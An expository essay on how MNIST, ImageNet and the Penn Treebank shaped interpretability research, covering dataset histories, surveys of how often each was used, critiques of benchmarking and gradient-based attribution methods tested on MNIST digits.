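# How MNIST, ImageNet and the Penn Treebank shaped which interpretability methods were studied

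## The three datasets and the study of what happens inside neural networks

Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers developed and demonstrated many of its methods on a handful of public datasets, three of which recur often: MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits; ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs; and the Penn Treebank, a collection of American English text with its grammar marked up, best known for its *Wall Street Journal* articles. Their makers built them to train and compare programs that read digits, name objects or parse sentences, and researchers later reused them to study how such programs work. This reuse may have influenced which methods researchers studied, since a method is easier to develop, and much easier to defend in print, when the data already contain something to check it against.

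### Networks, layers and activations

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of small arithmetic steps. Its working parts, the units, stand in layers. A unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through some simple function. In many networks that function just replaces negative sums with zero:

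$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is the constant, and $a$ is the unit's activation for this input. A training procedure sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on thousands or millions of examples, compares the outputs with the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

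*The MNIST Database*, the web page from which LeCun, Cortes and Burges distributed the digits, lists a network with a single middle layer of 300 units that misread 4.7% of the test images. The network takes in 784 pixel values and puts out ten scores, one per digit, so it has 238,510 weights and constants. A researcher can print all of them, along with the 300 middle activations for any image, but the printout doesn't show what the numbers stand for.

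Networks differ in how they connect their units. A convolutional network moves the same small grid of weights over every part of an image, so it can detect an edge or an ear anywhere in the image. The activations from one such grid form a channel, which researchers usually count as one unit. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a vector for each position in a text, and each layer updates that vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions. Researchers also call these vectors hidden states.

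Researchers compare networks using benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed task and scoring method. Researchers keep part of the dataset, the test set, out of training so that the score measures more than memorization.

An interpretability method is a procedure for finding out how a trained model produces its outputs, using its inputs, activations or weights. It should yield a claim about the model, such as that certain pixels raised the score for "5" or that a unit responds to dogs' ears. Such claims are hard to verify because an explanation can seem sensible to a person and still misdescribe the computation. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what the model computes. None of the three datasets can show directly whether an explanation is faithful, because their labels describe the digit, photograph or sentence rather than the network. Anyone who checks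 an interpretability method against the labels must therefore make a further assumption about how the network's workings relate to them.

### MNIST

MNIST's digits come from a large collection of handwritten characters that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in the early 1990s. NIST's training set came from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test set from 500 high-school students, whose writing was much harder to read. Programs with error rates under 1% on the employees' digits had error rates around 10% on the students'. LeCun, Cortes and Burges wanted results that did not depend on which set was used for training and which for testing, so they mixed the two. They put 250 students' digits in a new training set and the other 250 students' digits in a new test set, then added employees' digits until each set had 60,000. The new sets were ready by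 the summer of 1994, according to *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), a reconstruction of the dataset's history. MNIST's creators released all 60,000 training images but only 10,000 of the test images, possibly because computers were slow then.

NIST's original images were pure black and white, 128 pixels on a side. MNIST's makers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, keeping its proportions, and the shrinking blended black and white into greys. They then placed the box in a field of 28 by 28 pixels so that the digit's centre of mass fell in the middle, which left a blank border covering about half of every image. Each item in the finished dataset is a list of 784 whole numbers from 0 to 255 and a label from 0 to 9. The first training item, for instance, is a slightly crooked 5 labelled "5". The task is to predict the label from the pixels.

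Most publications show the MNIST digits in white on a black background because plotting software typically displays the value 0 as black. LeCun and colleagues describe 0 as white paper and 255 as black ink. The display colour doesn't affect a network, but the value 0 matters because a pixel with that value adds nothing to any weighted sum in the first layer.

MNIST is an easy task. A classifier with no middle layer, just one weighted sum per digit, gets 88% of the test images right. The early convolutional network LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95% of them without an artificially enlarged training set, and by 2012 a committee of 35 convolutional networks had reduced the error rate to 0.23%.

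Yadav and Bottou traced each MNIST image back to its writer. They found that students wrote the first 5,001 test digits and just 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999. The MNIST creators' page reverses the two groups, so researchers who test on only the first half to save time get the harder digits when they expect the easier ones. In most of the training file, students' and employees' digits alternate, and the employees' digits are grouped by writer, so half the images in an unshuffled batch may come from one person. The resampling program also left a faint periodic pattern inside thick strokes.

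A rounding error also put the average digit half a pixel off centre, and networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test set. This may be the most instructive of the flaws for interpretability, because it shows that even on MNIST a network's performance can depend on a property of the images that a person would not notice.

### ImageNet

ImageNet exists in two sizes. Deng and colleagues introduced the full collection in 2009, aiming to cover most English nouns with photographs. Its categories follow WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The competition of that name, which began in 2010, used a fixed subset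 of 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for use during development, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Papers often don't specify which size they mean, but when an interpretability paper mentions a network "trained on ImageNet", the phrase nearly always refers to this subset.

ImageNet's makers gathered photographs by typing category names into image search engines, in English and in translations including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. For the category *whippet* they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to compare each photograph with a definition of the category and decide whether it contained an example. Several workers voted on each image. The labels are quite accurate by ImageNet's own definitions. When Russakovsky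 and colleagues checked 1,500 test images themselves, they found 5 wrong labels.

But those terms are narrow. The workers answered a yes-or-no question about one category, and each image has one label, no matter how many objects it shows. If a photograph of a whippet on a sofa is labelled *whippet*, the label counts as correct, and a network that identifies the sofa instead counts as wrong.

Part of the collection is also labelled with the locations of objects. Workers drew bounding boxes, the smallest upright rectangles that contain the visible parts of each object of the labelled category. One worker drew a box, another checked that it was tight, and a third checked that every object had one. All validation and test images have boxes, as do 523,966 training images, about 40%. The boxes let researchers check where a program located an object as well as what it called it. They tend to be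 large, with the average object filling 35.8% of its image, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 categories.

In 2012 the organisers of the ImageNet competition replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The list of categories has not changed since, and 120 of the 1,000 are dog breeds, whereas PASCAL VOC has a single "dog" category. A network trained on the competition subset therefore gets unusually extensive training on muzzles and coats, which matters when interpreting what its units respond to.

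A typical ImageNet item is a colour photograph from the web with a label, such as *whippet*, and perhaps the coordinates of a rectangle around the animal. The main task is to name the category. Two common scores are top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's best guess, and top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

### The Penn Treebank

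A treebank is a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure drawn as trees. According to *The Penn Treebank*, by Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, the University of Pennsylvania's project ran from 1989 to 1996 and tagged about 7 million words by part of speech, about 3 million of which also received simple parse trees. The material included computer manuals, nursing notes and telephone conversations. Most later work relies on the newspaper portion, about one million words of the *Wall Street Journal* from 1989. *Treebank-3*, the catalogue entry by Marcus, Santorini and colleagues (1999), lists this portion as 2,499 stories from a collection of 98,732.

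A program made the first attempt at annotating this text and people corrected it, so the text is only half "hand-parsed", as it is often called. For the tags, *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) compared this procedure with tagging from scratch, using four annotators with graduate training in linguistics. Correcting took 20 minutes per thousand words and tagging from scratch took 44. Any two annotators disagreed on 4.1% of words when correcting and 7.2% when tagging from scratch. For the trees, a parser called Fidditch produced fragments, leaving every doubtful attachment open, and the annotators joined the fragments at about 750 words an hour.

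The first sentence of the *Journal* text is about a Dutch publisher, and researchers in the field know it so well that his death brought a tribute, Language Log's *The immortal Pierre Vinken*. Simplified a little, its tree looks like this:

```
S  (sentence)
   NP-SBJ  (noun phrase, subject)     Pierre Vinken, 61 years old,
   VP      (verb phrase)              will
      VP                              join
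         NP      (noun phrase)        the board
         PP-CLR  (prepositional)      as a nonexecutive director
         NP-TMP  (noun phrase, time)  Nov. 29
```

Below this level, each word has a tag from a list of 36 (plus 12 for punctuation and currency signs). For example, *join* is tagged VB, a verb in its base form, and *board* is tagged NN, a singular noun. A parser has to produce the tree from the words alone.

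Such labels reflect the annotators' and designers' decisions. The ending CLR in the example stands for "closely related", and annotators added it where they felt strongly that a phrase belonged with the verb. The treebank's makers had first hoped to distinguish a verb's essential complements from its optional additions, but Taylor and colleagues report that they gave up because they couldn't find a reliable test. The tag IN covers both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, because the tree shows which is which. Some labels are also simply wrong. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz estimated that about 3% of the tags in the first release were errors, and planned to reduce this to 1%. A method that agreed with those first tags on more than 97% of words would have to reproduce some of the annotators' errors.

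The name "Penn Treebank" also refers to a dataset that contains no parse trees. Mikolov and colleagues made it from the newspaper text in 2010 for language modelling, the task of predicting each word from those before it. According to *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset from Wikipedia, they lowercased the text, removed punctuation, replaced every number with the letter N, and kept only the 10,000 most frequent words, with one placeholder for everything else. The training portion has 929,590 tokens (words and line-end markers), and the placeholder accounts for 4.8% of the text. The sentence about Vinken loses his surname and becomes "pierre", the placeholder, and then "N years old will join the board as a nonexecutive director nov. N".

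The usual score for this task is perplexity. For a text of $T$ words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that did come next. A perplexity of 71, roughly the best result in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 71 equally likely words.

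Any finding about a network trained on the stripped text describes a network that never saw capital letters, commas or digits. Because the text is all lower case, a company called Integrated looks the same as the adjective in "integrated circuits". Two thirds of the vocabulary of WikiText-2, the smaller version of the Wikipedia dataset, falls outside the 10,000-word limit. Researchers also use a version of the stripped text for models that predict one letter at a time. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) points out that this version keeps the same restricted vocabulary and placeholder, although a model that spells its words needs neither.

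### Which answers a reader can check

Almost anyone can check an MNIST label at a glance, except for a few badly written digits. The correct next word in a newspaper sentence is even easier to check, because it is the word the journalist wrote.

Some ImageNet labels are easier for a reader to check than others. Anyone can see whether a rectangle encloses a dog, but far fewer people can tell whether the dog is a whippet. When ImageNet's makers collected votes on the labels, they needed perhaps five workers to settle whether a picture showed a Burmese cat, and far fewer to settle whether it showed a cat. The voters were ordinary web workers with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, so a breed label records agreement among non-specialists about a picture that a search engine had already returned under that name. ImageNet did not use experts, so a reader who wants to be certain of a breed label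 needs to consult one.

Treebank labels rest on expertise, so readers without it have to take them on trust. A newspaper reader can understand the Vinken sentence without knowing whether the label PP-CLR is right. Sometimes the experts could not decide either. In "a boatload of warriors blown ashore 375 years ago", the phrase beginning with "blown" may describe the warriors or the boatload. The meaning is the same either way, so the annotators recorded both possibilities.

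This difference affects how people judge interpretability methods. Anyone who looks at a heatmap over a digit or a dog can immediately judge whether it seems plausible. People can't judge by eye whether a hidden state encodes grammatical structure, so a researcher who claims it does has to compute a score against the annotators' labels.

### Testing accuracy on new images

Researchers had chosen designs and settings by their scores on the same test sets for years, so those scores might no longer show how well models would do on new images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set. They collected photographs from a similar period on Flickr, an image-hosting site used for the original dataset, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. They assembled 10,000 images in the same 1,000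 categories and tested existing models on them.

Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points for most. The best on the original images fell from 82.9% to 72.2% top-1 accuracy, and AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly moved. A straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one quite well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

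To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the gap into parts. Let $L$ be a model's error rate, $S$ and $S'$ the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ the wider populations of images behind them. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{tuning to the old test set}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{different populations}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point in either direction. If tuning to the original test set had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they followed more years of tuning, but they lost slightly less. The remaining explanation is that the two sets of images came from different populations, despite the care taken to match them. Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate photographs,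 which suggests that small choices in cleaning the data can move a score by ten points.

A retest like this needs a score that can be applied unchanged to the new data. Accuracy is such a score, since a predicted label is either right or wrong. To repeat an interpretability finding on new data, researchers first have to decide what would count as the same finding, which is often much less clear.

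MNIST allowed a tighter comparison, because its 10,000 released test digits came from the same pool as 50,000 others that were never released. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt those 50,000 from NIST's files. LeNet-5's error rose from 0.82% on the official test set to 1.08% on the rebuilt digits, and again the models kept nearly the same order. Part of the reason is that the models are tested on the same images, so only the images that one model gets right and another gets wrong affect their ranking. Suppose one model misreads 200 digits out of 10,000 and another misreads 170, with 40 errors that only the first makes and 10 that only the second makes. The margins of error around 2.0% and 1.7% overlap, but a 40-to-10 split is very unlikely to be luck. Yadav and Bottou concluded that a change in the kind of data is a far greater danger than heavy use of a well-made test set.

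## How often these datasets were used, and why researchers chose them

Most counts of dataset use in interpretability come from visual analytics, which builds interactive graphical tools for exploring a model or its data. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) reviewed 52 papers on such tools and recorded the data and models used in their examples. Nine papers used ImageNet, 7 used CIFAR-10 and 6 used MNIST. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Twenty of the tools worked on convolutional networks and 8 on recurrent ones.

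So at most 22 of the 52 papers relied on the three image sets, and CIFAR-10 was used in one more paper than MNIST. Subramonyam and Hullman give no count for the Penn Treebank. Their sample also mostly excludes papers that explained a model without offering a way to improve it. They started with 414 papers and kept only the 76 that presented an interactive tool, stated its design goals, evaluated it in some way, and explained how a person could use it to change a model. They then sampled 52 of those.

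*Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2024) reports a much larger count, in which MNIST comes first. It catalogued 542 visualization techniques up to September 2023 and found MNIST in 57, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 in 31, and ImageNet in 29. These image sets together cover at most 22% of the techniques, since some papers may have used more than one. The catalogue covers much more than neural networks, which is why 22 papers in it used a 1936 table of measurements of 150 iris flowers. The Treebank isn't among the 35 datasets that at least four papers used.

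MNIST was at least as popular in research on finding bugs in machine learning programs, a neighbouring field with quite different methods. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019), MNIST appears in 11 of the 35 studies that reported experiments.

| Survey | Papers or techniques | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramonyam and Hullman | 52 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
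| Chatzimparmpas and colleagues | 542 | 57 | 31 | 29 |
| *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* | 35 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

These figures partly support the premise. Researchers used a few image datasets far more often than any others, but those datasets don't account for most of the work. Whatever attracted interpretability researchers to MNIST also attracted researchers outside interpretability.

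*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) is the best survey of explainability research in general. It covers 606 papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, 312 of which introduced a method. Its main findings concern methods and evaluation and do not show which datasets were used most. The most common kind of explanation was feature importance, which scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output, and most methods explained single predictions. A more recent review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), lists the datasets most widely used for testing explanations built from human-readable concepts such as "striped", but gives no counts. The list includes CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, a set of bird photographs and a set of scenes, but not MNIST.

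### Tools for research data and tools for applications

*State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) sorted 67 papers by whether the tool served a real application. Researchers had tested 48 of the systems only on research problems, mostly in computer vision. The other 19 served applications in fields such as medicine, linguistics or games. Sixteen of those 19 used attribution (also called feature importance), and none used learned-feature methods, which try to show what pattern a unit or layer has learned to detect.

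La Rosa and colleagues count 40 attribution systems and 22 learned-feature systems among the 67. Subtracting the applied group leaves 48 systems, of which about half used attribution and 22 used learned features. If the 22 had been spread at random across all 67 systems, the chance of none being in the applied group would be about 1 in 10,000.

In this literature, researchers looked at what units detect only when they were working with research data. La Rosa and colleagues suggest that this is because applied tools have different users. A clinician wants to know why the program flagged a particular patient, and has little use for a catalogue of what each channel responds to. None of the ten systems meant for people without training in deep learning used learned features either. But the applied tools also had different data, often time series or game play, so ImageNet's influence could be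 part of the explanation. La Rosa and colleagues caution that the group is small and the result needs confirming. It would help to know whether hospital engineers using a convolutional network on their own scans would find learned-feature tools useful.

### Concentration across machine learning

Interpretability researchers took up these datasets at a time when machine learning as a whole was settling on fewer of them. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this with Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to the datasets they used. They grouped 26,691 papers into 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and image generation, and calculated for each task a Gini coefficient, the statistic economists use for inequality of income. If a task's papers use $n$ datasets, and dataset $i$ has $x_i$ uses, then

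$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j}x_j}, \qquad G_s = \frac{n}{n-1}\,G$$

The double sum compares every pair of datasets, and the correction on the right removes a small-sample bias. The corrected score is 0 when a task uses all its datasets equally and 1 when every use goes to a single dataset. For example, if a task has five datasets with 60, 16, 12, 8 and 4 uses, $G$ is 0.48 and the corrected score is 0.60, equal to the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

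Language research was an exception, because concentration grew more slowly there than elsewhere in every version of the statistical model and fell in some versions. Language researchers also borrowed datasets from other tasks less often. Borrowed datasets made up about 27% of dataset use in the median language task, compared with about 72% in the median vision task. Only 7.5% of image generation papers used data made for generating images. Interpretability researchers also borrowed datasets when they adopted MNIST, ImageNet and the Treebank.

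*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found a similar skew in the same catalogue. The most popular 5% of vision datasets had as many papers as the other 95% combined, and the most popular 10% of language datasets had as many as the other 90%.

The catalogue is biased because volunteers and a keyword search filled it, and it covers papers from before 2015 sparsely. The rise held up when Koch and colleagues cleaned the data in several different ways. They report separate results for vision, language and general methods but not for interpretability, so the rise gives background on interpretability research but doesn't measure it directly.

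The evidence above includes no usage figure for the Penn Treebank. Its absence from the visualization surveys is unsurprising, since they mostly covered vision research and language researchers tended to use datasets made for their own tasks. A count could also understate its importance, because researchers looking for grammar inside a network had few other collections of parsed sentences that large. Evidence of its influence therefore has to come from how language researchers designed their experiments.

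### Why researchers picked them

The simplest reason is that smaller images need less computation. An MNIST digit has 784 numbers, while an ImageNet photograph cropped to the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, counting three colour values per pixel. Some attribution methods run the network repeatedly on altered copies of one input, so a single heatmap may take thousands of runs. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), a study of how researchers could manipulate the evaluation of explanation methods in their favour, used 1,000 MNIST images but only 100 from ImageNet because larger images need more computation, according to the paper. Using fewer images makes the results less precise. A proportion near one half has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 images and about 10 with 100.

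ImageNet was the most used dataset among the 52 papers, even though MNIST takes fewer resources to work with. This was partly because researchers could download networks already trained on ImageNet. La Rosa and colleagues name such ready-trained models as one of the main reasons deep learning spread. A person who downloads an ImageNet classifier is largely committed to the dataset too, because the network's outputs are ImageNet's categories and its units were trained on ImageNet's photographs.

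Researchers now choose language models in much the same way. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of how language models handle facts and counterfactual statements. It uses the same two models as the original, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, both loaded from TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting the internals of language models. It also tests whether the findings hold for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

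Labels, boxes and trees give researchers something to score an explanation against, but it is hard to say how much this mattered. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three of the papers that introduced a method evaluated it only with anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. Those papers can't have used the annotations for scoring, though readers could still use them to see what a heatmap ought to highlight. Nauta and colleagues also explain that looking is not enough, because when a heatmap seems wrong, the viewer can't tell whether the method failed or the network is really using the wrong part of the picture.

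Clean labels matter too when an experiment depends on knowing the right answer. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), which compares methods for finding difficult or mislabelled training examples, uses MNIST and CIFAR-10 and rules out ImageNet because over 5% of its labels are wrong. ImageNet's organisers found a much lower rate, 5 errors in 1,500 images, but used a narrower standard. Clean, easy data can also limit what researchers learn. Subramonyam and Hullman cite the makers of CNNVis, a tool for inspecting convolutional networks, who said that MNIST made results easier to verify but was too simple to teach them much about diagnosing or refining a model.

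Researchers have a reason to reuse datasets from earlier papers, since a new method tested on new data can't be compared with an old method's published results. *X-SHIELD* (2024), which proposes a way of training networks so that their explanations improve, picks its datasets partly because two earlier explainability papers had used some of them. It adds two smaller photograph collections and ImageNet to cover other sizes. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* likewise notes that many of the methods it compares had used MNIST and CIFAR-10. Reuse is sensible in each case, but across a field an early choice, perhaps made for convenience, can last for years after it stops being convenient.

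There is less evidence about reviewers. Subramonyam and Hullman report that many authors implied that a well-known dataset made their work stronger, and Koch and colleagues argue that researchers reuse recognisable benchmarks to legitimise their contributions. Both claims are interpretations of what authors wrote or did. Neither study followed interpretability papers through peer review to see whether those with unfamiliar data fared worse, so neither can show whether reviewers demanded familiar datasets or authors only assumed they did.

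Prestige could draw researchers to a dataset even if reviewers didn't demand it, because papers that use a successful benchmark make it better known, which attracts more users. Koch and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, meaning that the rich get richer. They found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses in the catalogue.

### What benchmarking did to the wider field

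Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace these habits to a change in how AI research was judged. Until the 1980s, the field relied on what they call organic evaluation, in which peers weigh many qualities, including novelty, theoretical importance and explanatory power, and may take years to agree. Disappointed funders cut their support that decade, and the US government then pushed the field towards benchmarks, a kind of formal evaluation in which one or two standard measures give an immediate result. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits this shift to the military research agency DARPA, which had the money and authority to make shared tasks the norm.

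Koch and Peterson argue that this made progress fast and visible but narrowed the field, because benchmarks rewarded predictive accuracy and little else. Other values, including explainability, dropped out. When large datasets and fast processors arrived, deep learning could use them to improve scores, and it displaced approaches that could not. They call the result a monoculture. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes their argument that if only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, the safest choice is "incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

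The argument applies only in part to interpretability. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* counts a public ranking among the parts of a benchmark, along with the data, the task and the score. Interpretability researchers usually borrowed the dataset without the ranking. As late as 2023, La Rosa and colleagues were calling for benchmarks with well-defined data and tasks for visual tools. Without a ranking, researchers had no records to compete for, so any narrowing must instead have come from what was easy to build and show.

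Chess is a closer comparison. In *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the historian Nathan Ensmenger argued that using chess as AI's standard experiment shaped later research, much as the fruit fly had shaped genetics. Programs that searched through very large numbers of moves did well at chess, which gave researchers a clear way to show the value of search. They became very good at this kind of search but learned less than they had hoped about human thought.

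### The case for shared data

Shared datasets also helped the field. Koch and colleagues note that once a few rich institutions have paid to collect and label data, anyone can take part. They add that a field has to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it measures anything useful. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark people understood, changed minds. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", given that machine learning researchers put the test sets on the internet instead of locking them away as statisticians would have.

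The new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built supports this view, because the models ranked in almost the same order on it as on the original. *Position* (2026) is more pessimistic and cites work on a "benchmark lottery", in which the winning method depends heavily on which test set researchers choose. The two findings are compatible, because the new ImageNet set closely copies the original, while the lottery concerns the choice between different tests. An interpretability researcher who moves from ImageNet to medical scans is making that kind of choice.

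Familiar data also helps interpretability research because people know roughly what a digit classifier should attend to, so a bizarre explanation prompts them to check the method. But familiarity can mislead. Subramonyam and Hullman saw researchers validate tools by showing that the tools revealed patterns already known from earlier work, often in one to three chosen examples. This shows that a tool can help at least once, but not that it helps on average or would reveal something nobody was looking for.

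### Data, architecture or task

Architecture and task could explain much of the same pattern even if the datasets had no influence. Suppose researchers studied convolutional networks because those networks performed best on vision tasks. They would have used photographs because those networks process images, and heatmaps because a heatmap can be laid over a photograph. The choice of network would then have caused both the choice of data and the choice of method.

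Counts of papers can't show whether the dataset or the network architecture influenced the choice of interpretability method, because the two rarely vary independently. In Subramonyam and Hullman's list, eight of the nine ImageNet papers studied convolutional networks, and the ninth studied a network classed only as "deep". The papers on recurrent networks used other data, such as restaurant reviews and medical records.

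Two findings count against the idea that network architecture alone determined which methods researchers studied. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues classed 395 of their 542 techniques as model-agnostic, meaning they work with many kinds of model, so the network's design did not force the choice. La Rosa and colleagues found that attribution, as a broad category, appeared in roughly half of the papers every year, even as convolutional networks declined after 2018 and transformers rose to 42% of papers in 2021.

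La Rosa and colleagues concluded in their survey that the type of data affected the visual design of explanations much more than the underlying analysis. All the image attribution tools they surveyed used heatmaps, while most of the text tools showed attention weights, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, as a diagram of nodes and links. But any large set of photographs would have allowed heatmaps, so a claim about ImageNet has to rest on something specific to it, such as its bounding boxes, its dog breeds or the networks trained on it.

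Comparisons that hold one factor constant would be more informative. If researchers studying the same kind of network often judged heatmaps by location when their photographs had bounding boxes, but rarely when they didn't, the annotations would be the likely cause. If methods changed when transformers replaced convolutional networks on ImageNet, architecture would be the better explanation. Dates also help. The Treebank project ended in 1996, two decades before transformers, so its trees can't explain when researchers began looking for grammar inside those networks. The trees could still explain why researchers looked for the kinds of grammar that the Treebank's annotators had marked.

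## MNIST and heatmaps over pixels

An attribution map for an MNIST digit scores each pixel, and it is easy to see whether the map looks plausible. But several popular attribution methods multiply by the pixel values, and on a black background this makes the map look like the digit even when the network has learned nothing.

### From gradients to attribution scores

The simplest attribution map is the gradient. Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for one category, before the last step that turns scores into probabilities. The gradient $\partial S/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which that score rises as pixel $i$ gets slightly brighter. In a linear model, $S(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every image.

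A gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output, a problem researchers call saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Gradient times input gives pixel $i$ the score $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$. In a linear model that is $w_ix_i$, exactly what the pixel adds to the total. It doesn't cure saturation, since 2 times 0 is still 0. Integrated gradients does, by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual image:

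$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

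Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a black image as the natural baseline for object recognition. They demonstrated their method on photographs, medical images, text and chemical data, so MNIST can't be the reason they chose black, although black fits MNIST unusually well.

Three other methods are closely related. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, according to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), divides up the difference between the network's output on an image and its output on a reference image. For MNIST they used an all-zero reference because the background of the digits is zero. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model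 Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory. To score pixel $i$, it averages how much the expected output changes when that pixel is revealed, over every order in which the pixels could be revealed.

A linear model shows how similar the methods are:

| Method | Score of pixel $i$ in a linear model |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $w_i$ |
| Gradient times input; original LRP rules, up to scale | $w_i x_i$ |
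| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ |
| SHAP, if pixels are independent | $w_i(x_i - \text{average of } x_i)$ |

Every row except the first has a factor that comes from the image and the chosen baseline, and owes nothing to the network.

### Erasing pixels to turn an 8 into a 3

Sundararajan and colleagues derived their method from axioms because they distrusted experiments. If a score drops after someone alters an image, the attribution may be right, or the network may be reacting to an unnatural picture. MNIST reduces this problem because a pixel set to zero looks like background.

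Shrikumar and colleagues built their test on this. They trained a convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy, took images of an 8, and computed each pixel's score for "8" minus its score for "3". They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. If $o$ is the original digit, $t$ the target and $\tilde{x}$ the image after erasing, the result is the change in log-odds:

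$$\Delta = \big[S_t(\tilde{x}) - S_o(\tilde{x})\big] - \big[S_t(x) - S_o(x)\big]$$

A good attribution method should find the strokes on the left of the 8, and erasing them should raise $\Delta$ a lot. Across 1,000 images, the best results came from DeepLIFT with a rule called RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, did poorly.

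Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation, the problem integrated gradients was designed to handle, is uncommon on MNIST, so the digits were a poor test of its advantage. But in their second experiment, on simulated DNA, gradient times input sometimes gave far too much importance to weak matches with the patterns the network had to find. Using RevealCancel throughout the network worked best on digits, but on DNA it produced noisier scores than using it only in the fully connected layer.

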